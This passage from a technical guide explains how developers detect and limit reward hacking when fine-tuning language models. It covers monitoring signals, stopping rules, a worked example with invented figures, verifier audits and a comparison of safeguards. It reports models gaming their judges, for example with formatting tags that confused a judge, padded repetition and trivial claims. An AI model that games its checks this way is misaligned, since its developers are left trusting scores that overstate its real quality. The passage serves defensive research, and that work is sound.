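- **Repetition.** Count the share of four-word runs that have already appeared in the same response.
- **Diversity.** Sample eight responses to the same prompt and count how many have different openings or methods.
- **KL divergence.** Average the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model over the trained model's own responses.

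None of these measures has a safe value that applies to every run. Longer answers may be better, and a model's answers will vary less once it has learned the right method. The measures are most informative when they change quickly while the monitoring score stays flat. Late in the science run, every response reached the length limit, and most consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

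The same symptoms appear when a program rewrites prompts without changing the model's weights. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) compared several such programs. One produced prompts up to 14.7 times their original length, and another produced prompts that were 34% repetition. In one case, a 4,002-character prompt and a 350-character prompt both passed the check every time, but 11.6% of the longer prompt was repetition and human judges rated it lower.

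A developer can also look at what the model has just learned to pass. Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. With a weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during the medical run, while with the accurate judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. For a mechanical check, a developer can run a stricter check on the responses to prompts that the model has only recently begun to pass.

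They also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, they had the model answer every prompt ten times with the rubric in view, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns to write such answers unaided. It tracked the three-model panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or just before the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop early. However, each setting had only one run.

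The monitoring itself is worth testing. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study when gaming starts and whether a detector picks it up. A developer can do the same on a small scale by adding a known fault to a copy of the verifier, training briefly and checking whether the fault shows up in the charts.

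### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

Monitoring scores fluctuate, so a developer who decides when to stop by looking at the chart may wait for one more good result. A stopping rule written before the run prevents this. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple rule that stops a run after two consecutive falls in the monitoring score and keeps the best checkpoint.

The test used simulated reinforcement learning runs. Quality peaked and then declined in 60% of them, and rose throughout in the rest.

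| Stopping rule | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in the monitoring score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss stops improving | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| A fixed point, 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |

The loss did poorly because it levelled off at about the same time in both kinds of run. Requiring four consecutive falls almost never stopped a run. More frequent testing saved more of the planned computing time: 24% when testing every 5% of the way through a run, 10% when testing every 15%, and under 1% when testing every 30%.

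These results depend on the simulated curves, which were smoother than many real ones. With much noisier scores, the rule stopped only 69.6% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 14.0% of the healthy ones.

Real runs often level off, and the rule will then trigger by chance. If quality is constant and the noise is independent, three consecutive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice. Over ten evaluations, the chance that this happens at least once is about 77%. Stopping on a plateau does little harm, but the rule could also end a slowly improving run too soon. Requiring a minimum drop of about one standard error makes the rule more reliable.

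### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer trains a model to follow format constraints and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The training score is the share of constraints satisfied. The monitoring score is the share of 500 separate prompts on which an unrelated judge finds that the response both meets the constraint and answers the request.

| Step | Training score | Monitoring score | Unseen constraints | Median words | Repeated text | KL | Gamed, of 50 passes read |
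|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 38.0% | 30% | 310 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 55% | 46.2% | 36% | 305 | 2% | 3 | 0 |
| 200 | 66% | 52.4% | 41% | 290 | 2% | 7 | 0 |
| 300 | 74% | 55.8% | 44% | 270 | 3% | 12 | 1 |
| 400 | 81% | 56.6% | 44% | 225 | 4% | 19 | 3 |
| 500 | 88% | 53.0% | 42% | 160 | 7% | 30 | 9 |
| 600 | 93% | 47.4% | 39% | 95 | 12% | 46 | 17 |

Before training, the developer wrote down two rules. Training stops when the monitoring score is at least 2 points below its best at two evaluations in a row. The developer then keeps the checkpoint with the highest monitoring score, provided its median length is within 20% of the starting length, repeated text is at most 5%, and no more than 2 of the 50 responses are gamed.

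Training stops at step 600 because the monitoring scores at steps 500 and 600 are 3.6 and 9.2 points below the best. Selecting a checkpoint by training score alone would give step 600, and using only the monitoring score would give step 400. But the median response at step 400 has 225 words, below the limit of 248, and 3 of the 50 responses are gamed.

The developer keeps the checkpoint from step 300. Its monitoring score is 0.8 points lower than at step 400, a difference of 4 prompts out of 500, which is well within the noise. Between those checkpoints the training score rose by 7 points, so most of the extra passes were probably not good answers.

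The developer then reads 300 passing responses from step 300 and finds that 4 are gamed. The estimated rate of gaming is 1.3%, with an upper limit of about 3%. If the developer had decided beforehand to accept up to 5%, step 300 goes on to the final set of prompts. Otherwise the developer returns to step 200 and reads 300 responses from it.

The same procedure works for fixed preference pairs, with responses sampled from each checkpoint for the purpose.

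### Limits on which checkpoints count

*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes VERI-DPO, a method that uses limits like these. The task was to summarise a patient's hospital stay from medical records. An 8-billion-parameter checker compared each claim in a summary with the records and labelled it Supported, Not Supported (the records contradict it) or Not Addressed.

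Single labels were unreliable. In an audit, only about 29% of the checker's confident Not Supported flags were right, though this was much better than chance, since only about 8% of all claims were contradicted. The researchers therefore compared whole summaries, where errors in many labels can partly cancel out.

The model wrote eight summaries for each of 2,160 prompts. If a summary has $n$ claims, of which the checker labels $n_A$ Supported, $n_B$ Not Supported and $n_C$ Not Addressed, its score is

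$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12) - \text{penalties for repetition and boilerplate}$$

Suppose one summary has 16 supported claims, 2 contradicted and 2 not addressed, and another has 4 claims, all supported. The short summary has a lower error rate, 0% against 10%, but the long one scores higher, with 16 − 6 − 1 + 3 = 12 against 4 + 1 = 5.

Two summaries could form a pair only if their scores differed by at least 2 and their numbers of claims differed by no more than 6. The chosen summary could have at most one confident flag and at most two Not Supported labels, and the rejected summary had to have at least one confident flag. This gave 1,513 pairs for ordinary DPO.

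The researchers then picked the checkpoint with the lowest Not Supported rate on 48 development prompts, but only from those that met three limits. Each limit blocks a different way of lowering the rate without writing a better summary:

| Limit on the checkpoint | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| At least 80% of summaries pass a quality check | Degenerate text, such as one true statement repeated many times |
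| Average length at least 95% of the original model's | Very short summaries, which have little room for errors |
| On average, no more than 0.5 fewer claims than the original model | Vague sentences that keep the length but give the checker little to test |

None of these limits sets a maximum, so a model could still lower its error rate by adding easy claims, such as that the patient stayed in hospital. VERI-DPO's summaries did grow by 16%, which makes the human comparison below important.

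The main test used 120 prompts from 20 new patients. GPT-4o, which was not used to select the pairs or the checkpoint, also judged the claims.

| Method | Not Supported, training checker | Not Supported, GPT-4o | Supported claims, GPT-4o | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 | 1,855 |
| Imitating the chosen summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% | 12.8 | 1,865 |
| Best of 8 by the checker | 3.4% | 8.3% | 14.4 | 1,900 |
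| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% | 14.6 | 2,159 |

The error rate fell by 82% when measured by the training checker but by only 45% when measured by GPT-4o. The two judges were given different evidence, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but some of the improvement was probably specific to the checker.

Two researchers in medical text generation, neither a practising clinician, compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written them. Of their 100 judgements on factual accuracy, 56 favoured VERI-DPO, 18 favoured the original model and the rest favoured neither. VERI-DPO also led by 47 to 20 on preserving important information, which suggests that it hadn't merely added trivial claims.

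On records from 1,000 other patients, the gain was much smaller. GPT-4o's Not Supported rate fell from 11.2% to 10.2%, with almost no change in the number of claims.

Liu and colleagues also tried building pairs without the controls on claim numbers, repetition and boilerplate. The chosen and rejected summaries then differed even more in their Not Supported labels, but the trained models were worse. GPT-4o's Not Supported rate was 8.6% instead of 7.4%, and repetition was about five times as common. These results support using the controls. Liu and colleagues did not test removing the checkpoint limits, so their effect is unknown.

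Pairs that target one kind of error need a similar control, because a developer who counts only that error can end up keeping a worse model. Gupta and colleagues built pairs that ranked a missed polarising post as worse than a false alarm. With 330 filtered pairs, misses fell from 158 to 132 and false alarms rose from 137 to 155, a slight improvement overall. With all 721 pairs, misses fell to 64, but false alarms rose to 274 and the F1 score dropped below its level before DPO.

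### When training makes a good checker look bad

Developers may monitor the checkers as well as the model. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) found that one natural way of monitoring checkers works less well as the model improves.

Suppose a maths response succeeds only if it puts the final answer in a box and the answer is right, but a checker checks only for the box. To audit the checker, a developer takes new responses from the model, sorts them into successes and failures, and measures how often the checker scores a random success above a random failure, counting ties as half. This measure, called AUC, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance.

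Even a perfect box checker can't separate a success from a response with a wrong answer in a box, because both have a box. If $q$ is the share of failures that have one, the perfect checker wins every comparison with the other failures and ties with these:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-q)\times 1 + q \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

Before DPO training on GSM8K problems, 16% of the model's failures had a box, so a checker that detected boxes perfectly had an AUC of about 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. After training, the model nearly always used a box, and 96% of its remaining failures had one. The checker still detected boxes perfectly, but so few failures lacked one that its AUC fell to about 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. In a second task, designing simplified engines, the AUC of a perfect feasibility checker fell from 0.833 to 0.515 for the same reason.

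The audit can rank an inaccurate checker above a perfect one. After training on the engine task, a slightly inaccurate feasibility checker had an AUC of 0.532, compared with 0.515 for the perfect checker. The inaccurate checker's scores happened to carry a little information about the other requirement, which nearly all of the audit's comparisons depended on by then.

A developer who trusts the low score may retrain the checker on the model's latest responses. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with models that design programs for analysing heart recordings. A small classifier checked whether each program would fit a device's limits on time and memory. The researchers retrained two types of classifier on responses from each of two models, giving four settings.

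At first, every classifier perfectly distinguished programs that fit the device limits from those that didn't. Retraining on overall success lowered their average AUC from 1.000 to 0.719. When the retrained classifiers helped pick the best of 16 programs, the share of selected programs that broke the limits rose from 14.8% to 17.9%. About 15% was unavoidable because some sets contained no program that fit. Retraining with correct labels for the device limits did less damage, but in one setting the AUC still fell to 0.765 because the new data contained so few programs that broke the limits.

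The remedy is to test each checker on failures of its own requirement. For the box checker, that means comparing successes only with responses that have no box. Such responses become harder to collect as the model improves. At $q$ = 0.16, finding 100 of them takes about 120 labelled failures, and at $q$ = 0.96 it takes about 2,500. The developer should therefore save failures from the untrained model and use them in every later audit. When the researchers added an equal number of the original model's responses, correctly labelled, to the retraining data, the AUC stayed at 1.000 in all four settings.

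New failures may not resemble the saved ones, so the developer should add any that turn up later. A low score in the faulty audit doesn't prove that the checker is sound. In another experiment, an optimiser that exploited a real weakness in the checker produced the same symptom. The checker rated nearly all of the optimiser's designs as feasible, but only 1.8% were. The retraining experiments used small classifiers, so the amount of damage may differ when the checker is a language model.

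### Comparing the safeguards

A KL penalty is most useful when the model can easily fool the metric. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two small models on GSM8K. In one set of runs a program checked the answers, and in the other a weak language model judged them with the correct answer in view. The table gives accuracy on the test problems:

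| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. With the judge, it kept the larger model from collapsing. Without a penalty, the models had learned to add extra brackets and made-up formatting tags that confused the judge.

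The gradient penalty did best in every column. It discourages solutions where a small change to the model's weights would sharply change the reward, because the researchers argue that these solutions often game the reward. The size of the gradient also rose as gaming began, so plotting it gives another warning that takes little compute. But a trick that earns a steady reward would not trigger this warning. The results for the larger model also come from single runs.

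Stopping early doesn't restrict learning before performance peaks. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping when a detector found signs of gaming gave better results than a KL penalty. When preference pairs are regenerated each round, the equivalent is to run fewer rounds. This often sacrifices little performance, since the fourth round in Pang and colleagues' maths experiment added only half a point.

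Changing the checks during training makes any single trick for gaming them less reliable. Yang and colleagues left a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every step. On science questions, leaving out about half raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, according to the stronger judge. The best checkpoint's score rose much less, from 67.5% to 69.8%. Keeping the ordinary run's best checkpoint would therefore have helped more than leaving out part of the rubric and training to the end.

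Combining several metrics limits overoptimisation if they don't share the same fault. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) adds penalties for revealing the answer before the reasoning and for putting the reasoning outside the required section, two tricks from medical multiple-choice training. These penalties stop only those tricks, while a reward-model gate or the CALIF method of Yoon and colleagues covers more.

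| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Tricks that take the model far from its starting point | Tricks that the starting model already used | Slower learning, sometimes a lower final score |
| Early stopping or fewer rounds | Decline after the peak | Gaming that begins before the peak | Lost gains if the rule triggers too soon |
| Changing the checks | Tricks that depend on one fixed criterion | Faults that every version shares | Writing and testing the variants |
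| Several metrics | Errors that only one metric makes | Qualities that none of them measures | More computing time, and weights to choose |
| Human spot checks | Kinds of gaming that nobody expected | Rare cases and subtle errors | Skilled readers' time |

Early stopping and human spot checks are worth using in every run, because neither changes what the model learns from the metric. A developer can reasonably start with a weak KL penalty or none when the metric is an exact check that has passed an audit, but some penalty is the safer default with a learned judge. If the spot checks reveal a trick that the model uses often, the developer should repair the metric and train again from a checkpoint saved before the trick appeared, because a stronger penalty would only slow the model's adoption of a trick that the metric still rewards.
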